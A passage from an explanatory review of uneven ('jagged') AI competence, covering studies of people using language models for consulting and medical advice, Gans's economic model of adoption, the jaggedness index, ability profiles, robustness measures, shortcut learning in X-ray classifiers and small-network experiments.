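GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might well identify the point in the interviews, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about today's systems. The researchers also picked the brand case, so the experiment can't show how often consultants encounter tasks like it. But the consultants' difficulty in spotting a polished wrong answer, even in their own line of work, may carry over to newer models.

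### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. For each of the ten scenarios, three doctors had agreed on the right level of care and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

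The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models from 2024 or to a control group, who were told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

The models did well on their own when they received the full text of a scenario:

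| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care, working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was.

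Some of the models' advantage in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a long answer had a better chance than a short one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the choice of care allowed only one answer, and GPT-4o and Command R+ still did better alone than any group of participants using a model.

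### Where the conversations broke down

The first loss, shown in the table, is that the models mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

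The models also made mistakes. Two gave a good answer, then added wrong suggestions when the participant supplied more detail. Others gave too much weight to a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In the worst case, two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

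The second loss came after the model made its suggestions. It suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions that participants then gave as their answer, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the model's suggestions at random would have been almost as accurate, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

A few participants explained how they decided. Two seem to have treated the model like a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back information and used it to check the model's suggestions, which is a much better test because it doesn't depend on how the answer sounds. Some participants also steered a conversation away from a mistake, so people without medical training can sometimes manage a model's errors.

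Ordinary tests of the models did not reveal these problems. Bean and colleagues scored each model on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored under 20% on the matching scenario. As with the altered medical exams, the original exam score poorly predicted results under other conditions. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores across the scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

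Real patients might do better or worse than the participants. They know their own symptoms and don't have to pick them out of a text with irrelevant details, but they may be frightened or in pain. The researchers tested no reasoning models and expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks. It is unclear whether people using them would also do better, since a model can't take a symptom into account unless the user mentions it, either unprompted or in answer to a question.

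### Too much trust and too little

Unlike the consultants, who accepted a wrong answer, many participants in the medical study failed to use a right one. Doctors have made the same mistake. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and again the AI did better alone.

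Telling people to trust AI less would have helped the consultants with the brand case, but it would have hurt these doctors and reduced the consultants' gains on the product assignment. People need to know when to trust a system, and they can't learn that from a general warning.

People also have this difficulty with AI systems other than language models. Margondai and colleagues discuss an analysis that pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, and conclude that simply combining the two often gives worse results than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used simple classifiers that predate current models, and their results varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. None of the studies mentioned here repeated the consultants' assignments with a newer model.

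### Why one success misleads

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed in 2024 that people who see a language model succeed at one task expect it to succeed at related tasks, as they would with a person. This expectation is less reliable for AI systems because their abilities are less closely correlated than people's.

Suppose half of all bookkeepers are skilled. A skilled one gets any given task right 90% of the time and an unskilled one 30%, so a bookkeeper picked at random has a 60% chance of success. A client sees a new bookkeeper reconcile an account correctly. The probability that this bookkeeper is skilled is now

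(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

and the chance that they will also get a tax form right rises from 60% to

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%

Now suppose an AI tool also has a 60% chance of success on each task, but success on one doesn't change its chance of success on the other. A client who reasons as before will expect a 75% chance of success on the tax form, when the actual chance is 60%.

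The same habit can make people too pessimistic. If the bookkeeper had got the account wrong, the client should have lowered the estimate for the tax form to 37.5%. A client who lowers the estimate for the AI tool in the same way may stop using it, even though its chance of getting the form right is still 60%. Someone who sees a chatbot recommend walking to the car wash might conclude that it can't do mathematics.

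Real systems fall between the two cases because their abilities are partly related. Neither of the experiments above isolated this kind of inference. The consultants may have relied on GPT-4 because it had done well earlier, or because the answer in front of them looked good.

### What a user who knows only the average should do

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats the decision to use an AI system as a problem of missing information. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes that users know how good the system is on average but not how good it is on their particular task.

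In his model, every possible task is a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answer at scattered points and fills in the answers between them. The right answer varies unpredictably along the line, so the system becomes less reliable as it gets further from the points it knows. For a task at *x*, between known points at *a* and *b*, its expected squared error is

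error = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two adjacent known points. The error at the midpoint is 0.5 for a gap 2 units wide and 2 for a gap 8 units wide. The average error across a gap is one-sixth of the gap's width.

The value of using the system for a task is

value = 1 − error / *q*

where *q* is the error at which it becomes no better than doing without. It is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, and low when a mistake could ruin someone. A user who can't see the error on each task should adopt the system only if the average value over all their tasks is at least zero.

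The catch is in how to take the average. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge, with spans that are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres. But a person who walks across spends only a fifth of the distance on short spans, so the average they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If *q* is 1, the user can tolerate an average span of 6 metres. Someone who looked only at the 5-metre average would adopt the system, expecting a value of about 0.17 per task (1 − 5/6). The actual value would be about −0.13 (1 − 6.8/6).

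Now suppose the user can tell which kind of span a task is on. They use the system on the short spans and do without it on the long ones, which gives

0.2 × (1 − 2/6) ≈ 0.13

The same system is now worth having. A user who could see its exact error on each task would do better still, because it is reliable near the pylons even on a long span.

Improving the system can substitute for knowing where it fails. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres long, and the average span the user experiences is 3.4 metres. Using the system for everything is now worth about 0.43 per task. Even the long spans are worth crossing, so the user no longer needs to know which span a task is on. A smaller improvement that cut the average from 6.8 metres to 6.2 would be worth nothing to a user who can't tell the spans apart, because they still wouldn't adopt the system.

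If the known points are scattered at random, the average gap a user experiences is exactly twice the ordinary average. Gans infers that a benchmark can make a system look twice as reliable as it is in use. This holds if the benchmark weights every gap equally and the user's tasks are spread evenly along the line. Few benchmarks or workplaces are likely to meet these conditions. A firm whose tasks all fall in short gaps would find the system more reliable than its score suggests.

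### When the higher score is the worse choice

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a revised version of the paper, gives a more general condition. A system does worse at work than on a benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses it for most are the ones it handles worst.

Suppose a shipping company wants to automate its letters and invoices, and can buy one of two tools, Quill or Tally. The questions on the public benchmark are split evenly between letters and invoices, but 90% of the company's work is invoices.

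| | Letters | Invoices | Benchmark score | Accuracy at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | 98% | 70% | 84% | 72.8% |
| Tally | 84% | 80% | 82% | 80.4% |

Quill has the higher score but does much worse at the company. To find how much accuracy a tool loses, take the company's share of each task, subtract the benchmark's share, multiply by the tool's error rate on that task, and add up the results. For Quill, this is

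(0.1 − 0.5) × 2% + (0.9 − 0.5) × 30% = 11.2 percentage points

If a correct result saves the company $5 and an error costs it $20, a tool has to be right 80% of the time to break even. Over 10,000 tasks, Tally would make the company about $1,000 and Quill would cost it $18,000.

The company could do better than either by using Quill only for letters and leaving the invoices to its staff. Each letter would be worth 0.98 × $5 − 0.02 × $20, or $4.50, so 1,000 letters would bring in $4,500. Quill is the best choice for the letters, which are a tenth of the job, even though using it for the whole job would have been a disaster. Nobody could work this out from the overall scores of 84% and 82%.

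Gans therefore recommends that providers report performance by task category, so that organisations can reweight the results to match their own mix of tasks. To do this, an organisation has to know its mix, and his model covers when it is worth auditing that mix before buying. A jaggedness index wouldn't be enough, because the organisation needs to know which tasks the tool does badly.

### Would training, confidence scores or better reports help?

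In the consultant experiment, the group that received brief training in how to write prompts did worst on the brand case, so the result doesn't support such training. Training people to check answers against the source material might work better. Harvard Business School recommends training people to exercise judgement instead of outsourcing it, but the experiment didn't test that.

Systems could also show users how confident they are, but this can help only if their confidence is lower when the answer is wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly gave confidence ratings of 80% to 100%, regardless of their accuracy. In Gans's model, a user with a very noisy confidence signal is no better off than one with no signal. Displaying such a signal could even do harm if people treat it as they would a colleague's confidence, as two participants in Bean and colleagues'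 study seem to have done.

Gans suggests training a separate program to estimate a model's chance of error, checking the estimates against actual results, and sending doubtful cases to a person. A company that did this wouldn't have to rely on the model's assessment of itself. The proposals are reasonable, but his argument for them is theoretical, and the person who receives a doubtful case still has to judge it correctly.

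Users could also learn a system's weak points through experience. Gans calculates that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. For example, the two people who described the same haemorrhage and got opposite advice could not have predicted each other's advice from their own conversations.

Reports by category are easier to use, but their value depends on how the categories are drawn. Both of the consultants' assignments could reasonably be called "marketing", and an average for marketing would have hidden the difference between them. Narrower categories need more test questions. With 100 invoices for each tool, the 10-point gap between Quill and Tally would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the company couldn't be sure which was better. With 400 each, the margin would be about six points.

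## How can unevenness be measured across many tasks?

A general-purpose model does thousands of kinds of tasks, and the tests for them use different scales. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 13 out of 15 on a mathematics competition and 41% on a set of visual puzzles. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on each test.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, convert each score to human standard deviations:

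z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then clip extreme values, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Otherwise a single skill at which computers are vastly better than people, such as multiplying large numbers, would swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

J = √(average of (z − average z)²)

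An index of zero means that the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same margin on every task. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is

(1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50

Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, gets 0.91 because it improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method. The last column below shows the result of the same formula for a model with perfect scores.

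| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 out of 15 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 15, z = 2.50 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% (22.8 points) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 100%, z = 1.57 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

A model that got everything right would still have an index of 0.47. It would have to lose more than three marks in mathematics to bring the index down to zero.

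The ceiling on the mathematics test can also make a model's abilities look more even than they are. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles. If its mathematical ability had improved by just as much, the real gap would not have changed. But its competition score could rise by only 0.51, so the index would still have fallen to 1.01, more than four-fifths of the way to the 0.91 that Morris and colleagues calculated. Finding out how much of the fall was real would require a harder mathematics test.

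Clipping has a similar drawback. A model that is 3 standard deviations ahead of people on one task and 30 ahead on another counts as equally good at both. If it is more than 3 ahead on every task, its index is zero, however much its lead varies.

Morris and colleagues set no threshold above which a model counts as jagged. One way to interpret a model's index is to estimate how many people would have one that high, since only the group average is zero by definition. If people's scores on the two tests were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 14 would have an index of at least 0.91, and about one in 380 would reach 1.50. The real proportions could be quite different, partly because the mathematics average comes from competitors and the puzzle average from a general sample.

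### How much depends on the choice of tasks?

Adding a third test could move Gemini 2.5 Pro's index from 1.50 to anything between 1.23 and 2.05. The index would be 1.23 if the model's result on the new test fell midway between its other two results, and 2.05 if it did as badly on the new test as the formula allows.

The index also tends to be lower when it is calculated from fewer tasks, even for the same model. If a model's z-scores over all possible tasks were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the index would average 0.56 for two randomly chosen tasks and 0.92 for ten.

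An average score for each task also hides differences within a task. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models in strategic games, introduces a measure called "local jaggedness" for how much a model's performance differs between similar games. When the researchers randomly split each game's data in half and ranked nine models on each half, the two rankings correlated only moderately (0.57). Llama 3.3 70B ranked as the most uneven model in both halves and Qwen 3.5 as the second most uneven, so the measure could identify the most uneven models but could not reliably rank the others.

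Choosing questions carefully can make up for having fewer of them. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, sorted difficult questions into 25 groups according to which models failed them. Most of the groups contained questions from several benchmarks, so the same models often failed questions on different subjects. Saban then ranked another model's weaknesses using a small sample of questions. Fifty random questions ranked about 67% of pairs of weaknesses correctly. Fifty questions spread across the groups ranked about 90% correctly, as did 500 random ones. The comparison somewhat favours Saban's method, because the method samples from the same groups it has to rank.

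### A profile of ten abilities

A single index doesn't show what a model is bad at. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a profile of abilities as well as a total. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing which of people's test results tend to correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points.

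| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got no points for storing memories because it could not, for example, recall an address a user had given it earlier in the day. It lost points for retrieval because it often made things up.

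The total more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but whether the profile became more even depends on whether the ability to store memories is included. The standard deviation of all ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, but when the score for storing memories is left out, it fell slightly, from 2.7 to 2.6.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one reasonable choice among others and that the total can be misleading. A model with 90 points but none for storing memories would in effect have amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also warn that developers can hide a weakness by compensating with another ability. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time. This takes a lot of computation and fails when a job lasts weeks, but for a short job the user may not care how the model remembers.

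The comparison with people is less exact than the definition suggests. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every skill on the list, so most graduates would presumably score lower. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming a comparison group, but objects that it does not specify whether a model must show these abilities on its own initiative or only when prompted.

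### Estimates from more tests

Morris and colleagues left estimating the jaggedness of real models to later research. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) used results from many benchmarks to estimate four skills for AI models and for nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

The best models were probably ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge. They roughly matched skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and on abstract puzzles they were probably better than average adults but worse than experts. This profile is uneven, although the lead in science is partly due to what the tests measure. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and people with a PhD in the field scored 43%, a gap that reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.

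People also came out ahead on a fourth skill, answering older types of test question, but only because nobody had given those tests to recent models. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test and test-taker had a score, so the lab had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at every skill. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs gave a different result, with the best models below average adults on the puzzles.

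The lab also assumed that a strong skill can make up for a weak one. It tried assuming instead that a task requires every skill at once, but that calculation didn't produce a stable answer. The estimates may therefore understate the damage from a single serious weakness, such as having no long-term memory.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, from the same lab, discusses ADeLe, a scale that doesn't depend on human scores. A language model rated 16,108 questions for difficulty on 18 dimensions, such as spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A tested model's level on a dimension is roughly the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right. This level stays the same when researchers test more models, unlike the model's position in a ranking.

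However, ADeLe handles uneven models poorly. Suppose a model is excellent at mathematics but knows almost no natural science, and it fails a question that needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 science. ADeLe assigns each question to its most demanding dimension, so it counts this as a failure in mathematics and ignores it when calculating the model's science level. The resulting profile understates the model's mathematical ability and can miss its lack of scientific knowledge.

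### Effective robustness

Brittleness requires a different measure because it concerns performance on the same task under changed conditions. Suppose one image classifier gets 80% on a standard test and 75% on photographs from a new source, and another gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate robustness from general accuracy as follows:

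effective robustness = accuracy under changed conditions − accuracy predicted from the standard test

Effective robustness is a classifier's accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy predicted from its standard test score. The prediction comes from a trend line through the results of ordinary classifiers. If ordinary classifiers that get 80% on the standard test typically get 70% on the new photographs, a classifier that gets 80% and then 75% has an effective robustness of 75 − 70 = +5 points. If those that get 90% typically get 82%, a classifier that gets 90% and then 76% has an effective robustness of 76 − 82 = −6 points.

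In practice, Taori and colleagues found much smaller gains when they compared 204 classifiers. One of the best, trained on 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on a new version of the standard test. The trend predicted a loss of 8.6 points, so its effective robustness was +1.1. People do about equally well on both versions, so harder pictures probably don't explain the remaining drop.

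A classifier can score well on this measure and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers on groups of neighbouring video frames, counting the worst answer in each group. The classifiers did 6.7 points better than predicted on average. But adversarial training also lowered their overall accuracy, and their accuracy on the video test was on average 8.5 points lower than without it. Taori and colleagues call the difference in test accuracy with and without such a remedy relative robustness, and recommend that a remedy improve both measures.

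The result also depends on the standard test used for the prediction. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes how CLIP, a model trained on pictures with text, seemed far more robust than ordinary classifiers. But *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) predicted accuracy from several standard tests instead of one, and CLIP's advantage disappeared. Pictures unfamiliar to an ordinary classifier may be familiar to a model trained on other data. This problem is likely to be worse for frontier models, whose training data may include almost anything on the internet.

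### What makes a comparison with people fair?

People and models should get the same information and instructions, but this is hard to arrange. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of spotting pedestrians. A program can use only what its developers trained it to recognise, while a driver can't ignore a lifetime of knowledge about how pedestrians behave. People also get tired during a long test, so their scores may fall for reasons unrelated to skill.

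The right time limit and tools depend on the purpose of the comparison. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people, which suits a study of mental ability. An employer would learn more by giving models and people the tools they would have at work. If a model is scored on the best of four attempts, the person should be too.

Researchers should also describe the people they compare a model with. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *Author Correction*, note that some studies don't report how many people took part or how expert they were. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test with four options per question, the policy lab's figures put skilled generalists at 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and experts in the field at 81%. A model that scored 50% would do much better than the generalists and much worse than the experts.

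Without a measured human score, it is easy to assume that people make no mistakes. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for critics' bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. On the car-wash question, for example, more than a quarter of people also wrongly chose to walk.

Finally, testers shouldn't use model failure as a reason to choose a task. Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, excluded every question that a leading model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). GPT-4o then scored 2.7%. The questions were hard, but excluding the ones models could answer also made a low score inevitable.

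A test made of questions that existing models find hard can quickly become easier for new models. Taori and colleagues describe Swag, a test of everyday inference whose creators had removed questions that were easy for existing models. When the test came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. In a set of photographs chosen because one classifier had misclassified them, weaker classifiers did little better than guessing, while for stronger ones each extra point on the standard test came with at least eight more on the selected photographs. To compare models fairly, researchers could select the questions before seeing any model's answers.

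### Performance and competence

Even a fair test measures only what a system does on that occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, addresses this problem using cognitive science's distinction between competence, the knowledge or ability inside a system, and performance, the behaviour that testers observe. For example, a fluent speaker who stumbles over a word still knows the language. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky.

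Firestone asks when a machine's strange failure shows that it lacks an ability and when the failure is only superficial. One way to find out is to change a test demand unrelated to the ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that such demands can hide what a model can do. For example, a model required to answer on the first line may fail a question it could solve if it reasoned first. If it succeeds once the testers drop that rule, the original score underestimated its competence. A score can also overestimate competence, as when a model has memorised the exam.

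The distinction can be abused because a model's defenders can dismiss any failure as a mere performance failure. They should have to say in advance what change would remove the failure, and then test it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues raise the opposite danger in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), which includes a case study of how human bias can distort the interpretation of results. A tester who assumes that a machine must solve a task the way people do may wrongly conclude that the machine can't solve it.

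Whether competence or performance matters depends on the question. A researcher deciding whether further training is necessary needs to know about competence. Someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know how it performs under their own conditions, because an ability they can't bring out is of no use to them.

### Which measure answers which question?

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
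|---|---|---|
| Does the model have the same pattern of strengths as people? | Jaggedness index | Depends on the tasks, and test ceilings can lower it |
| What is the model good and bad at? | Ability profile | Each ability's score is still an average |
| Do its results differ between similar tasks? | Local jaggedness | Needs a lot of data to rank models reliably |
| Does it cope with changed conditions better than its ordinary accuracy predicts? | Effective robustness | Depends on which standard tests supply the prediction |
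| Did a remedy improve accuracy under changed conditions? | Relative robustness | Covers only the conditions tested |
| Does it succeed on every attempt? | pass^k | Doesn't show how serious a failure is |
| How much could the best opponent gain against it? | Exploitability | Testers can usually find only a lower limit |
| Does an agent behave consistently and predict its own errors? | Agent reliability measures | An average can hide a rare disaster |
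| How accurate will it be in a particular workplace? | Scores by category, weighted by the workplace's tasks | Categories can hide differences within them |

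## What causes uneven competence?

A jaggedness index or an ability profile can show where a model is weak but not why. To find a cause, researchers have to change one thing about a system's training or inputs and see whether the failure gets better or worse. This is easiest with small systems whose training data they control completely, so the best-tested explanations don't necessarily apply to frontier models.

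### The network that recognised the hospital

Shortcuts arise because training rewards the use of any cue that reduces errors, even one unrelated to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats them as a general problem, with examples from vision, language and game-playing agents. If a shortcut caused a failure, making the cue more informative during training should improve results on data from the same source but not from elsewhere.

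Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. On new X-rays from the two combined, its AUC was 0.931, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Its AUC was only 0.805 on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from NIH and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

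The combined score was higher than either separate score because knowing the hospital helps so much. About 92% of the test pictures with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without it did. A program that ignored the pictures and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of

(1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the published version of the study, gives 0.861 for such a program. It also reports that a separate network correctly identified which of these two hospitals a picture came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most other parts of the picture also revealed the hospital.

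This proves that the cue was available, but it doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues therefore built five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the pneumonia rate at each hospital varied between groups.

| Pneumonia rate: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new pictures from these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
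|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on pictures from the same hospitals and the worse they did on pictures from Indiana. The improvement is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

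Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two sets of images apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a network could use the type of scanner as a shortcut for predicting it.

Testing a network at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

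The ruler beside malignant skin lesions is a similar cue, but the evidence for it is weaker. People noticed the association in an already trained network, whereas Zech and colleagues varied the strength of their cue and measured the effect.

### When several rules fit the training data

Shortcuts explain why a network learns the wrong rule, but not why two networks trained on the same data can learn different rules. Suppose every training picture of pneumonia shows both a cloudy patch on the lung and a certain hospital's label. A network can classify every picture correctly by using the patch, the label or both. Nothing in the training data favors the patch over the label, so which rule it learns may depend on the network's random starting values.

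In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Classifiers with nearly equal scores on the standard test could differ much more on altered pictures, a problem the researchers called underspecification. A developer who picks the classifier with the best test score may therefore be choosing its other weaknesses by chance.

Underspecification and shortcuts can occur together. In the example, the label is a shortcut, and underspecification explains why some networks use it and others don't. The two problems have different remedies. Retraining from a new starting point might remove a weakness that arose by chance, but it won't help if the training data strongly favour the shortcut, as they did in the most unbalanced X-ray groups.

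### Learning a task without fully learning its parts

A network may also give good final answers without properly learning an intermediate step. Tsiokos studied this in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), using a game in which he could calculate the right answer to every question.

A board in this game has four records, each of which puts a weight in one of five slots. The weights in slot 1 determine the board's category. A total of 12 or less is low, 13 to 23 is neutral, and 24 or more is high. There is also a hidden switch, which starts off. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it as it was. The switch then sets the odds for the next board:

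| Switch | Next board low | Next board neutral | Next board high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The task has a lower layer, adding up the weights, and an upper layer, working out the odds. The networks received the records but not the totals, and they learned only by predicting the next category.

Suppose the first board has weights of 9, 9 and 8 in slot 1. They total 26, so the switch turns on. The second board has weights of 9 and 4 there, which total 13, so the switch stays on and the next board will most likely be high. A network that mistakes the 13 for a 12 will act as if the switch had turned off. The second board alone doesn't determine the answer, because the switch would be off if the first board had been low.

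The networks were almost perfect on ordinary sequences. Tsiokos measured an average gap of at most 0.0003 bits between their predicted odds and the true odds, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that reads the current board perfectly but ignores earlier ones.

He then constructed sequences in which a high or low board came before as many as eight neutral ones. Here he measured error as half the sum of the differences between the predicted and true odds. In the worst case, each of the three networks had an error of about 0.25. Giving the "off" odds when the switch is on produces an error of

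½ × (1/4 + 0 + 1/4) = 0.25

so at worst the networks did about as badly as if they had the switch the wrong way round. The average barely reflected this because long neutral runs are rare. The chance that the next eight boards are all neutral is (1/4)⁸, or one in 65,536.

Tsiokos tested what the networks had learned about the totals using probes, simple classifiers for reading a quantity from a network's internal state. Probes could read the slot 1 total on 97% to 98% of boards. For the other slots, which don't affect the prediction, they were right on only 5% to 10% of boards, less than before the networks were trained. In another version of the game that required all five slots, probes could read all five totals on 88% to 95% of boards. The networks had mainly learned the parts of the lower layer that they needed.

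They hadn't learned even those parts perfectly. In a later experiment, three networks trained identically except for the random seed misread 58, 328 and 87 of the game's 24,435 possible boards. Nearly all of the misread boards had totals close to a cutoff between categories. The large differences between the networks are what one would expect from underspecification.

The strongest evidence that the intermediate step matters comes from changing how the networks received the totals:

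| Training condition | Boards misread by each of three networks |
|---|---|
| The network learns to calculate the totals, but its prediction doesn't receive them | 331, 725, 637 |
| The prediction also receives the calculated totals | 117, 43, 39 |
| The prediction receives the exact totals, encoded as proportions | 317, 121, 10 |
| The prediction receives the exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |

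The networks in the first two rows had the same training data, so gaps in the data can't explain the difference between them. A network can calculate a quantity and still not use it properly. The last two rows show that the format matters too, even when the information is the same.

Further training can also damage a step that a network has already learned. Tsiokos started with networks that calculated the totals perfectly and trained them on the prediction alone. After a single update, they got only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right. Smaller updates did much less damage.

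Tsiokos doesn't claim that this explains all of the failures. Even with exact totals in the best format, only one of three networks passed all of his tests. He examined 42 sequences on which networks without the totals had failed, and linked 20 of the failures to a misread board but couldn't explain 19 others. He also doesn't claim that the networks carry out the two layers separately, or that his constructed sequences show how often a network would fail in use. The networks were tiny, with about 40,000 adjustable values each, and he describes the extension to larger systems as "a test to run".

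### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

Gaps in the training data can produce a similar result more simply. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 grid until they are in order. He wrote a million random boards and their solutions as sequences of symbols, and the model learned to predict the next symbol. On 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, it made exactly the same moves as the program that had produced the solutions. It solved two of the other four by a different route.

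Yet the model failed on a board that was one move from being solved. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

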